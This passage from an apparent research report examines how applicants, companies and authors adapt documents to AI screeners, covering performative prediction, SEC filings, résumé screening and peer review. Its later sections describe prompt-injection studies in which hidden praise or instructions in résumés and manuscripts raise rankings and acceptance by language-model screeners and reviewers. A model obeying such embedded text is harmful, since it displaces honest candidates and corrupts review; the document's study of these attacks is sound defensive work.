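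Visible rewording could have the same result if language models make it cheap enough. If each point costs 0.1, an applicant could spend up to 10 to win a prize worth 10, enough to raise the score by 100 points, the whole scale. But the official can at least read the reworded text and discount it.

Raising the cost of the trick or lowering its chance of success does help. In the example, a hidden instruction is no longer worthwhile once it costs more than 10. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) observe in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* that an authority whose only tool is its rule can only give an easily faked feature less weight or ignore it, so they add audits to the theory. A screener is in a worse position than most such rules because it can hardly ignore the text of the dossier.

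### Whether retraining settles

In strategic classification, the authority anticipates how applicants will respond. Many organisations instead retrain the model after they notice that the data have changed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when they do this repeatedly.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears while that model is in use. The authority deploys θ, collects cases from D(θ), finds the model that fits them best and deploys that one next. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best model for the cases that its own use produces, so this procedure returns it unchanged. The theory requires assumptions about how strongly applicants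 respond, but not about why. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) treats this as the main difference from theories that start from what applicants stand to gain and lose.

Suppose an agency subtracts a discount from every score to allow for flattering wording. Applicants inflate their scores by 10 points in any case, and by another half a point for every point of the current discount. Each year the agency sets the discount equal to the inflation it has just measured:

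next discount = 10 + 0.5 × current discount

The discount starts at 0 and rises to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, halving its distance from 20 each year. At 20, applicants inflate by 20 and the agency subtracts 20, so neither amount changes further.

If applicants react more strongly and the factor is 1.5, the discount goes from 0 to 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and keeps growing. It would stay constant at −20, but from any other starting point its distance from −20 grows by half every year, so it never settles. With a factor just below 1, the discount does settle, but slowly, as *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes in restating the condition. Getting within a tenth of the original distance from the stable value takes four rounds with a factor of 0.5 and 22 with 0.9.

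More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how far the distribution of cases moves for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the settings or the data change. The ratio εβ/γ corresponds to the 0.5 in the example. (If the agency minimises squared error there, β and γ are equal, and the condition is that ε is below 1.) Retraining therefore settles if applicants don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. At or above the limit, there are cases in which it never settles.

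Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with data on 18,357 borrowers, who could adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the simulated borrowers reacted weakly but did not settle when they reacted strongly. A method that changes the model by a small step each time also settled when reactions were weak, although none of the tested values met the theory's condition for that method. The theory's conditions are therefore stricter than necessary, and retraining might still settle for an agency that doesn't meet them.

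### Retraining on submissions that have already adapted

Rewriting the tool's stored prompts in response to last year's files has much the same effect as retraining the language model, so an agency that does either is in this loop.

A stable screener may still be unfair. When the discount settles at 20 points, it is accurate on average only because applicants inflate by 20. A company that describes its results plainly gets a score 20 points too low, so it has to inflate to be judged correctly. The agency would not notice this from the new files, because the discount matches the data.

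A stable model is also not always the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close together when applicants react weakly and the error function is well behaved. When applicants react abruptly, a stable model may not exist. One of their examples can be adapted to a screener whose setting runs from 0 (trusting) to 1 (suspicious). Every applicant games if the setting is below one half, and none does otherwise. An agency that starts out trusting finds gaming everywhere and moves to 1. It then sees only clean files and moves back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. The best setting is exactly one half, but an agency that followed its data would abandon it, because nobody games at that setting and the screener looks more suspicious than the data justify.

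*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a broad family of updating methods avoids such endless swings, without assuming anything about how people respond. Over time, these methods do about as well as the best single model would have done in hindsight. They converge to a stable mixture, in which the authority picks among several models at random. In the example of the suspicious screener, the mixture would consist of settings just above and just below one half, and about half of the files would still be gamed. This is an advance on the 2020 result, but it guarantees stability rather than the honest files an agency also wants.

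Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution of cases, whenever the authority uses it. This looks doubtful for a drug agency, because companies keep learning and buying better tools. The same screener could face more skilful dossiers in its third year than in its first. Replacing the underlying model, as the FDA did when it moved Elsa from Claude to Gemini, could also undo any stability reached by then.

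The other assumption is that the authority eventually learns the truth about past cases. A bank finds out which borrowers defaulted, but a drug agency may learn about a rare harm only years after approval, and it may never learn whether a drug it rejected would have been safe. If the agency instead trained a screener on reviewers' past conclusions, and those reviewers had relied on summaries of adapted dossiers, the screener would learn to repeat their mistakes. Retraining might then converge quickly on a way of reading dossiers that companies had shaped.

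The same problem could affect testing. If the FDA refreshed the datasets behind REN Bench with recent submissions, files written with Elsa in mind would become part of the standard for judging Elsa. Submissions from before June 2025 are free of that influence because Elsa did not yet exist. They would make a useful comparison set, although they will become less typical of new applications every year.

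## Securities filings rewritten for machine readers

Both theories assume that companies rewrite their documents once they know how software judges them. The best field evidence for this comes from the US stock market, where listed companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and many investment funds use software to read them. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied 324,607 such reports from 2004 to 2016. Companies that expected more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process and used fewer of the words that software counts as bad news.

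### Counting machine readers

Outsiders cannot see what a fund's software reads, so Cao and colleagues counted downloads. The SEC used to publish a log of every request to EDGAR, its public database of filings. The researchers classed an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day or if the log identified it as a web crawler. To estimate how many machines a company could expect to download its next report, they took the average number that had downloaded its reports over the previous four quarters, counting only the first week after each report appeared.

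Machine downloads of securities filings rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. Among the large investors the researchers could trace, Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade on statistical models, downloaded the most. Software may not have analysed every filing it downloaded, so the count is an upper limit on machine reading. However, trading started sooner after reports with more expected machine downloads, which suggests that funds were acting on what their software extracted.

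The researchers also scored how easily software could process each report, including how easily it could separate the tables from the text. Reports expected to get more machine downloads scored higher, while downloads by people made no difference. Cao and colleagues contrast a 2005 report from the restaurant chain Applebee's, whose first table lacked the tags that software uses to recognise tables, with a 2012 Bank of Hawaii report that tagged its tables, rows and cells. The two reports look much alike in a web browser.

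### A word list that changed the rule

In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial reports. Until then, researchers had mostly counted negative words with a general-purpose dictionary from Harvard. Almost three quarters of the words classed as negative in that dictionary, such as "liability", are usually neutral in finance. The new list became standard in software that measures the tone of reports.

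Its publication works as a natural experiment because it changed how machines judged reports at a time companies did not choose. If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding the listed words after 2011, but they had no new reason to avoid words that only the Harvard dictionary treats as negative.

Cao and colleagues found that after 2011, a company with nearly six times as many machine downloads as another (one standard deviation more) used about one fewer listed word per thousand, beyond any difference that existed before then. The average report has about 16 per thousand. Use of Harvard's negative words did not fall, and by one estimate it rose slightly, which suggests that some companies replaced listed words with synonyms. Software that counted listed words would rate such a report as more positive, even though a person would still see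 the bad news.

The effect was usually smaller than a sixfold difference in downloads suggests. Downloads grew so fast that the year and a few company characteristics, such as size, account for 92% of the variation. Downloads for two otherwise similar companies in the same year would typically differ by a factor of less than two. On the study's estimates, that corresponds to only two or three fewer listed words in every 10,000. Companies were making small changes to their reports, and few can have rewritten them entirely for this purpose.

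The response varied with what companies stood to gain or lose. It was about a third stronger among those with the greatest need to raise money, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. It was about 40% weaker in the industries most exposed to lawsuits, and the evidence for that is firmer. Strategic classification predicts both results, since companies that need money gain more from a favourable reading and those exposed to lawsuits risk more by slightly distorting the truth.

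### Other explanations for the change in wording

The financial crisis had ended by 2011, so companies had less bad news to report. This could partly explain why "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined" were among the words whose use fell most across all companies, by between 10% and 35%. It is a poor explanation for the main result, which compares companies within the same year. Cao and colleagues also adjusted for profitability, growth and stock returns, and their estimate barely changed when they added accounting misstatements, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives.

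Use of negative words followed similar trends in the top and bottom thirds of companies by machine downloads until 2011, then diverged. This is evidence against the possibility that companies with many machine readers were already dropping negative words. The start date is slightly uncertain because the list had circulated as a working paper since 2009, though other papers had cited it only ten times before 2011.

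Company size is harder to rule out as an explanation. Machines download the reports of large, heavily traded companies more often, and such companies might have hired better communications advisers after 2011. The study's adjustment for size rests on the assumption that size affected wording in the same way before and after the list appeared. The comparison with the Harvard dictionary helps, because advisers who made reports more positive overall should have reduced negative words from both the list and the dictionary.

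Advisers might also have used the list to learn which words worry human investors. The study cannot fully exclude this, since funds with reading software also employ human analysts. It also infers motives from patterns in the text, because nobody watched the companies edit. Anecdotal evidence of adaptation to machines comes from Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, who took coaching to avoid phrases that trading algorithms might pick up. On balance, such adaptation is the most likely explanation for the divergence after 2011, but its exact size is uncertain.

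### When the software began to read whole sentences

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that accounts for word order and context. Swapping one word for a synonym is less likely to change BERT's score, so a company that wants a better one may have to rewrite or remove whole sentences.

The SEC's public log ended in June 2017, so Cao and colleagues needed other measures of machine readership. They used the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs, and the supply of people with information technology degrees in the states where the company's investors had their headquarters. The second measure is useful because a company's writing style can hardly have influenced where its investors are based.

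One study examined Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), the part of an annual report in which managers explain the results in their own words. After BERT's release, companies with more AI-equipped investors reduced the share of negative sentences in this section by more than other companies did.

BERT is distantly related to the models behind today's screeners, so this test is closer to the FDA's situation than the word list is. It is also weaker, partly because the data run from 2016 to 2019 and omit 2018, leaving only one year after BERT's release. The researchers also classified the sentences with FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text that dates from 2020. Companies could not have practised on it in 2019, and may have been responding to better software in general. If companies were removing sentences, that matters more than swapping synonyms, because human readers lose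 the information in them.

### Investors' machines and the regulator's

The traced downloaders were hedge funds, banks and brokers. The study does not measure how companies respond to software used by the SEC itself, so it provides only limited evidence about a drug or patent office.

It was unusually easy for companies to tailor their filings to machine readers. Anyone could count the listed words in a draft before filing it, and companies could see from the SEC's log, about six months late, how often machines had downloaded their earlier reports. A drug company has far more at stake, but it has no such list for Elsa and no log of what Elsa was asked.

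A fund that feels misled can sell its shares or change its software, but it cannot penalise the company as a regulator can. The weaker response in industries exposed to lawsuits suggests that legal threats restrain companies, though it does not show how much.

Companies adjusted legally required filings for a modest reward, and applicants could do the same with regulatory submissions. The adjustments may also have made the measure less useful, since counts of the listed words became worse at predicting stock returns after 2011. We would expect this decline from performative prediction, but Cao and colleagues point out that trading signals often fade once researchers publish them, even if companies don't change their wording.

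### Filings written with language models

Newer studies cover reports from the period when ChatGPT and similar models came into wide use. Their samples are smaller or their methods less well documented, and commentators often claim more than the measurements support.

Keren Bar-Hava, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, first studied 108 MD&A sections from 27 large American companies between 2021 and 2024. Their tone became steadily more positive even when financial results got worse, according to *Is AI Coming for your MD&A?* (2025). In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025), Bar-Hava then proposed two scores from 0 to 5, which ChatGPT and Gemini assign after reading a section:

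- The AI Orientation Score measures how far the text suits a machine reader, judging by features such as structured formatting, measurable language and an impersonal, consistent tone.
- The AI Manipulation Exposure Index (AI-MEX) looks for signs of managed tone, such as upbeat language despite poor results, missing performance figures and repeated positive words.

Bar-Hava scored 80 sections from 20 companies on orientation and AI-MEX. Orientation scores rose between 2021 and 2024, and companies with weak finances had higher AI-MEX scores. By 2024, more than 60% of the companies scored high on both.

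These results are suggestive at best. A rising orientation score could mean that companies write for AI, write with AI or just write more clearly. Clear headings and measurable statements are signs of good writing for people too, and language models tend to produce structured, impersonal prose. The AI-MEX result is partly circular because the index counts upbeat language despite poor results, which gives companies with poor results one more way to score points. The two models mostly agreed, but they could share the same mistakes. The study also doesn't compare companies with many machine readers to companies with few, the comparison that made the 2011 test persuasive.

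Bar-Hava wants regulators to use AI-MEX scores when they review filings. *Writing MD&A for Robots* (2025), a commentary for securities lawyers, suggests companies may want to check how their own disclosures score. If both happened, AI-MEX would become a target, much as the 2011 word list did.

Estimates of how much text AI writes are also rough. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* says AI wrote up to 4.5% of new corporate disclosure text in 2024, but it does not name the study behind the figure. *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) reports that ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise have AI write first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings, which executives then edit. Editing can hide the signs that detectors look for, so the true share of AI-written text may be higher.

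Using AI to write is not in itself evidence of gaming. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive than other language, but that managers with stronger motives to mislead investors used less of it. Analysts' forecasts were also more accurate where companies used more AI text. These findings are the best evidence against treating every polished disclosure as manipulation. However, managers who want to mislead may take more care to edit out traces of AI, in which case a detector would undercount their use.

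Research on the risk sections of company reports is less encouraging. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study in which AI made these sections easier to read but more standardised and less specific to the company. Prices also reacted less to filings with more AI text. AI may therefore help a manager who explains things badly on a call and still replace a company's particular risks with generic ones. The loss of detail would matter more to a drug reviewer, since a general warning about liver safety is no substitute for the nine cases in the migraine trial. The problem would be worse if screeners preferred AI-written text, as some experiments on hiring suggest they do.

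Companies can also respond to machine readers by disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* reports that after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, companies whose disclosures received more AI processing published less voluntary information. The proposed explanation is that AI errors make deliberate silence harder to notice, and that investors who worry about these errors give companies less credit for what they do disclose. A company cannot withhold a required report this way, but the rules leave some of the content of most filings to the company's judgement.

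### Where clearer structure ends and managed tone begins

The law firm Cooley's *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters* tells companies to state that adjusted EBITDA (a measure of profit) rose 12% instead of writing about "meaningful progress". This is benign optimisation because it also gives human readers a fact the vaguer phrase left out.

Dropping "declined" only to get a better score from the software is presentational gaming, but it is hard to prove from one report, since the word may have disappeared because nothing declined. The case is stronger when a company replaces the words that software counts but still reports the same bad news. Even then, the evidence in Cao and colleagues' study comes from thousands of reports taken together and would not prove that any single company gamed the software.

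Clearer structure can also give companies more to gain from managing their tone. In the theoretical model that accompanies the study, funds trade more heavily on a report their software can read well, so a favourable tone moves the price further. The companies with the greatest need for money improved their formatting more and cut more of the listed words. This is no reason for a regulator to discourage clear formatting, because poor formatting can also hide bad news. Companies that wrote in more complicated language were less likely to make their reports easier for software to process.

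A regulator can remove companies' control over formatting by requiring them all to use the same format. The SEC did this for financial statements between 2009 and 2011, when it phased in a standard machine-readable format. The rule covered the numbers, but managers could still choose the words around them.

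## Job applications written by AI and screened by AI

In hiring, language models often write the whole application as well as judge it, whereas listed companies adjusted their wording only slightly to suit investors' software. A July 2025 survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse found that 67% of American candidates had used AI in their job search and 22% had used it to apply on their behalf (Dodds, 2025, *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*). More than 90% of employers use some automated system to rank or filter applications, though not always a language model. Researchers can test screeners on résumés far more easily than on confidential drug dossiers, so the evidence from hiring is more direct than anything available about Elsa.

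### What a tailored application used to show

A tailored application used to take time, which made it informative. Economists call this signalling. If capable workers find tailoring easier, they do more of it, and employers can infer ability from the result. Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted which workers would finish the job. After language models spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish.

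Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired the most capable fifth of workers 19% less often and the least capable fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model fitted to older data, so they estimate the effect of losing the signal completely and do not count actual hires. Without proposals, employers could not judge ability well, because reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences between workers. Proposals can stop being useful without anyone deceiving employers, because everyone can produce a good one.

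### Screeners that prefer certain models' writing

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models favor their own writing when they screen résumés. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools were common. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then chose between its own summary and the human one. After the researchers adjusted for writing quality, the major models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human ones, or roughly 84 to 91% of the time.

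In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their summaries with the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. In comparisons between two AI-written summaries, DeepSeek-V3 clearly preferred its own, while GPT-4o had no consistent preference. Telling the screener to ignore who wrote a summary, or adding votes from smaller models, cut the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%. The models tested are now about two years old.

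Once most applicants use AI, the comparison between one model's writing and another's matters more. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) used ten job advertisements and 50 real CVs for each. Each of eleven models wrote a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of the models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone and both together, producing 414,000 scores. The other two models were small ones that an applicant can run free on a laptop.

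When screeners saw only the letters, they scored those by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate and those by Llama-3.1-8B, one of the laptop models, 0.53 points below it. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points, and GPT-4o-mini, previously a close second, fell slightly below average. The laptop models stayed at the bottom.

A difference of a tenth of a point can still matter near a cut-off. Pagan and colleagues split each pool in half by the screener's own scores for the CVs, then gave the two halves letters written by different models. In the worst pairing, the stronger half used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger candidates fell out of the top half even when everyone used the same model, and the mismatch pushed out about 1.8 more. The effect is about as large as the screening's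 ordinary noise, and real applicants don't divide so neatly by ability and model.

Which screeners are least affected by who wrote the letter depends on whether they also read the CV. The researchers ranked the eleven letters for each candidate and measured how far each writer's average rank was from the middle. With letters alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least affected and Gemini 3.5 Flash the most. With the CV added, Gemini 3.5 Flash became the least affected, at about 0.6 places per writer, and DeepSeek V3.2 the most, at about 1.4. An employer that tested screeners on cover letters alone could easily pick one that is more affected than others when it also reads CVs.

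The researchers matched CVs to jobs themselves, and no human recruiter judged the candidates. The study is good evidence that scores depend on which model wrote the application, but not that employers hire worse staff as a result.

### An advantage without a lie or hidden text

Screeners scored letters higher for being close in meaning to the job advertisement and, to a lesser extent, for being easy to read. They scored letters lower if they were broken into many paragraphs. About twenty ordinary features like these explained almost as much of the variation in scores as which model wrote the letter did, so there is little sign that screeners respond to a hidden signature.

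An applicant can therefore gain without lying or concealing anything. The researchers told the models not to invent credentials, all the letters for a candidate drew on the same CV, and the letters contained no text hidden from human readers. Part of the advantage is benign optimisation, since people also like readable letters that address the job. The rest is presentational gaming only if the applicant picked the model to please the screener. Most applicants probably just use the tool they have, so an employer has nobody to punish. Applicants who can only afford a free model lose marks without knowing it, an example of the unequal costs studied in work on strategic classification. An employer that wants to remove the advantage has to change the screener, for instance by varying the model.

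### Hidden text in a pool of ten

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and found hidden text in 1% of them. By their breakdown, only about one résumé in 1,400 contained instructions to a model.

Hidden text in résumés looks more like a spike in 2024 in Zhang and colleagues' longer dataset than the recent rise they emphasise. The share of résumés with any hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Applicants were already hiding keywords before language models became common in screening, because older software searched for them. The researchers call their overall figure a lower bound, but it may not be one, because their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flags were wrong. They found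 no hidden text in 100 résumés that had passed, but a sample that small is compatible with up to 3% of such résumés containing it. Companies' own estimates vary even more. Greenhouse told Dodds that 1% of applications contained such tricks, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup put the share at roughly 10% of the résumés that one of its systems scanned.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text worked. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial résumés. Two models each ranked ten candidates for an IT support job. One or more résumés contained an extra sentence that added no qualifications and either praised the candidate or told the model how to judge the résumé. In some pools every candidate had five years' experience, the minimum for the job, while in others half had five years and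 half had ten.

The table gives the average number of places gained when just one candidate adds the sentence.

| Who adds it | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A stronger candidate in a mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

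Equal candidates start in place 5.5 on average, so the average gain can be at most 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a sentence of praise raised a candidate by an average of 4.2 places, usually to the top or near it. GPT-4o-mini was mostly unaffected by praise but often followed an instruction.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that in mixed pools a weaker candidate can "occasionally" outrank a stronger one, but this understates their result for DeepSeek-V3.2. The five weaker candidates start in eighth place on average at worst, so the 6.5-place gain from adding an instruction moves a candidate to an average place of 1.5 or better. A candidate with half the experience therefore usually beat nearly all of the stronger ones. Praise disrupted selection by quality much less than instructions did, and hardly at all with GPT-4o-mini.

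All the candidates met the minimum requirements for the job, so the experiment does not show that an unqualified person would get through. How the employer sets up the screener also matters a lot. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that separating the résumé from the instructions and stating who may give orders cut compliance with requests embedded in the résumé from about 96% to below 6%.

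### What happens when many applicants do it

With DeepSeek-V3.2, the advantage of adding a sentence shrank as more of the ten equal candidates did it, and approached zero once about eight had. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern for instructions. Some of this decline is arithmetic, because there are only ten places. Even if a model ranked every candidate who injects above all the others, a single injector would gain 4.5 places on average, five would gain 2.5 each, and ten would gain nothing.

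These gains push honest candidates down the ranking, because every place one candidate gains is a place another loses. If one candidate gains 4.2 places, the other nine lose about half a place each on average. If eight candidates gain a quarter of a place each, the other two lose one place each. A small average gain can therefore mean a larger loss for the few who abstain, and a candidate who expects most rivals to inject has a reason to do the same to keep up. Baxi and colleagues did not measure these losses.

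Injection may do less lasting damage than AI writing if every applicant uses it. Employers on Freelancer.com could judge ability partly from tailored proposals, until everyone could produce them. An injected sentence never contained information about ability, so if all candidates add one, the model might go back to comparing their experience. The experiment can't confirm this for mixed pools, because only the stronger or only the weaker candidates added an injection at any one time.

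### When policing AI-written text helps

An employer tired of identical letters might run an AI-text detector and reject whatever it flags. Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that this can lead some people to use AI more and others to submit worse work, and they identified the conditions for each outcome.

Detection can increase AI use when the detector looks for features that make AI text worse and people can edit those features out. This holds however severe the penalty is. Detection never increases AI use if nobody can edit the text to evade the detector, or if the detector looks for a feature that improves the text, such as polish. In the second case, though, applicants may add typing errors to avoid detection.

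Policing AI use is most likely to improve applications where the AI writes worse than the applicant would alone and the detector is hard to fool. It is likely to do harm where the AI contributes useful substance. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that current detectors are easy to evade and can misclassify the work of non-native English writers. Their model assumes that people know exactly what will trigger the detector, which few job applicants do.

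A detector of AI-written text also might not restore the information about workers' ability that employers on Freelancer.com lost. Tailoring was informative because capable workers put more effort into it. The time an applicant spends removing words that suggest AI use is probably a weak indicator of whether they can code.

### From job seekers to drug companies

Most job applicants have little to lose with any one employer, but good candidates risk more than weak ones. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, told Dodds that most recruiters refuse to talk to a candidate they catch using hidden prompts. A good candidate may therefore lose an interview that a weak one would not have got anyway. Similarly, a start-up whose only drug did badly in its trial has no later application to protect, so apart from legal penalties, its risk is closer to a weak candidate's than to a large drug company's.

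The finding that gaming stops helping applicants when everyone does it is the least likely to apply to regulatory submissions. Job candidates compete for a fixed number of places, but a drug agency judges each application against a standard. If fifty companies used a trick that worked, all fifty could benefit. Public tenders are more like hiring, because one bidder wins at the others' expense. So are queues in which a screener decides whose file an official reads first.

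Screeners' preference for certain kinds of prose probably carries over to regulatory review, since it comes from the models and not from the job market. Its size in a drug review is hard to guess. In Pagan and colleagues' study, adding the CV to the cover letter removed almost three quarters of the largest advantage, and a dossier contains far more evidence than a CV, so the effect may be smaller there. However, if retrieval software picks out a narrative section and misses the data tables, the model is in roughly the same position as a screener reading only the cover letter. None of these studies tested regulatory documents.

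It may also be hard to tell who planted a hidden instruction. Max Leaming of ManpowerGroup told Dodds that recruiters or résumé services might be adding the text, since some earn money from successful applications. Drug companies also pay outside firms to write and assemble parts of their dossiers.

The loss of signalling should matter less to a drug agency than to an employer. AI makes a good trial report easier to write, but the company still has to run the trial. Reviewers may take a careful, consistent dossier as a sign of a careful company, and that sign will become less reliable as AI lets any firm produce one. An agency also has less reason to care whether AI wrote the text. In the migraine dossier, it needs to know whether all nine liver cases are included.

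## Hidden instructions in papers sent for peer review

A scientific paper resembles a drug dossier more than a résumé does. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a long technical document to experts, who look for flaws and recommend whether to accept it. An editor or committee makes the decision. The experts are short of time, and some use a chatbot for part of the work. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of the reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, were written with AI assistance.

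Peer review differs from regulatory review mainly in that many reviewers who use a model are breaking the rules. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46% ban AI in peer review, 32% allow it under conditions and the rest give no guidance, according to figures that Lin cites. An author's hidden instruction therefore works only if a reviewer uses AI anyway. If each of four reviewers has a 15.8% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, although some may use it only to polish their own text. A company that files with an agency known to screen with a model is more likely to have its instruction read by one. It also has more to gain, because a trick that adds 2 points to one review out of four raises a paper's average by only half a point.

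### The July 2025 discovery

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (1 July 2025) reported that 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for good reviews. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science.

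Lin searched the site six days later and found 18 such manuscripts. With the same searches, Lin found none on four other preprint sites or, at that time, in published papers. Lin searched for phrases like those in the known cases and would have missed instructions worded differently, so 18 is a minimum.

The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. A KAIST professor told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the practice and would write guidelines on AI. A Waseda professor defended the text as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences ban it. Later that month, Gibney (2025) reported in *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* that some of the papers would be withdrawn from preprint sites.

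Lin rejects the Waseda defence because the hidden instructions in all 18 manuscripts would help their authors if a model followed them. An author who only wanted to expose AI use could have asked the model for something useless, such as a review of a different paper. An author who hides a request for a good review can claim it was a test if someone finds it, and otherwise keeps the good review.

ICML's organisers took a similar view in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. They called hidden requests for a favourable review scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. They compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one. However, they accepted hidden text meant only to detect AI use, and used it themselves the next year.

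### Experiments with very different results

The manuscripts are evidence that authors tried to influence AI reviews, but not that they succeeded. Researchers have since tested whether hidden instructions work by adding them to papers and having models review the papers.

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, published in JAMA Network Open. They prepared four versions of a urology paper, one without deliberate flaws and three with flaws in the methods, results or discussion. Three models reviewed each version 30 times under each set of conditions. No reviews recommended acceptance without the hidden instruction, but nearly all did with it. The instruction also reduced the share of reviews that found every flaw planted in the methods, from 56% to 26%. However, the study used only one paper, so the repeated reviews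 show how consistently the models treated that paper, not how they would treat others.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading AI conferences. A simple hidden instruction raised the average rating only slightly, from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10.

Five other studies help to explain the gap:

- Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, counted how often two chatbots did what the hidden text asked.
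- Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tried to reverse chatbots' verdicts on medical manuscripts.
- Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, compared ten models with human reviewers.
- Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, told the models to review strictly.
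- Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, an October 2026 benchmark, tested complete reviewing systems built from language models.

| Study | Design | Models | Papers | Effect of the hidden instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues | Repeated reviews with and without the instruction | Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini | Four versions of one paper | Acceptance rose from 0% to nearly 100% |
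| Tomazini and colleagues | Instruction opposed each model's first verdict | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Opus 4 | 180 | 84% of verdicts changed (57% to 100% by model) |
| Torrielli and colleagues | Counted how often the model complied | ChatGPT, Gemini | NeurIPS and ICLR papers, 5,600 experiments | 78% compliance for ChatGPT, 86% for Gemini |
| Keuper | Instruction added to the extracted text | Ten models | 1,000 | Six models gave favourable ratings to 99% or 100% of papers |
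| Teo and colleagues | Reviewing systems scored rejected papers | Four systems, using Claude or GPT models | 50 | Average score rose by 0.3 to 1.3 points in the three systems that give scores |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | Models told to be rigorous | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 400 | Average rating rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points in two models, with no clear change in the third |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reference papers showed the model what each rating meant | GPT-5-mini | 1,441 | Average rating rose by 0.35 points |

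### Why the same model can give opposite results

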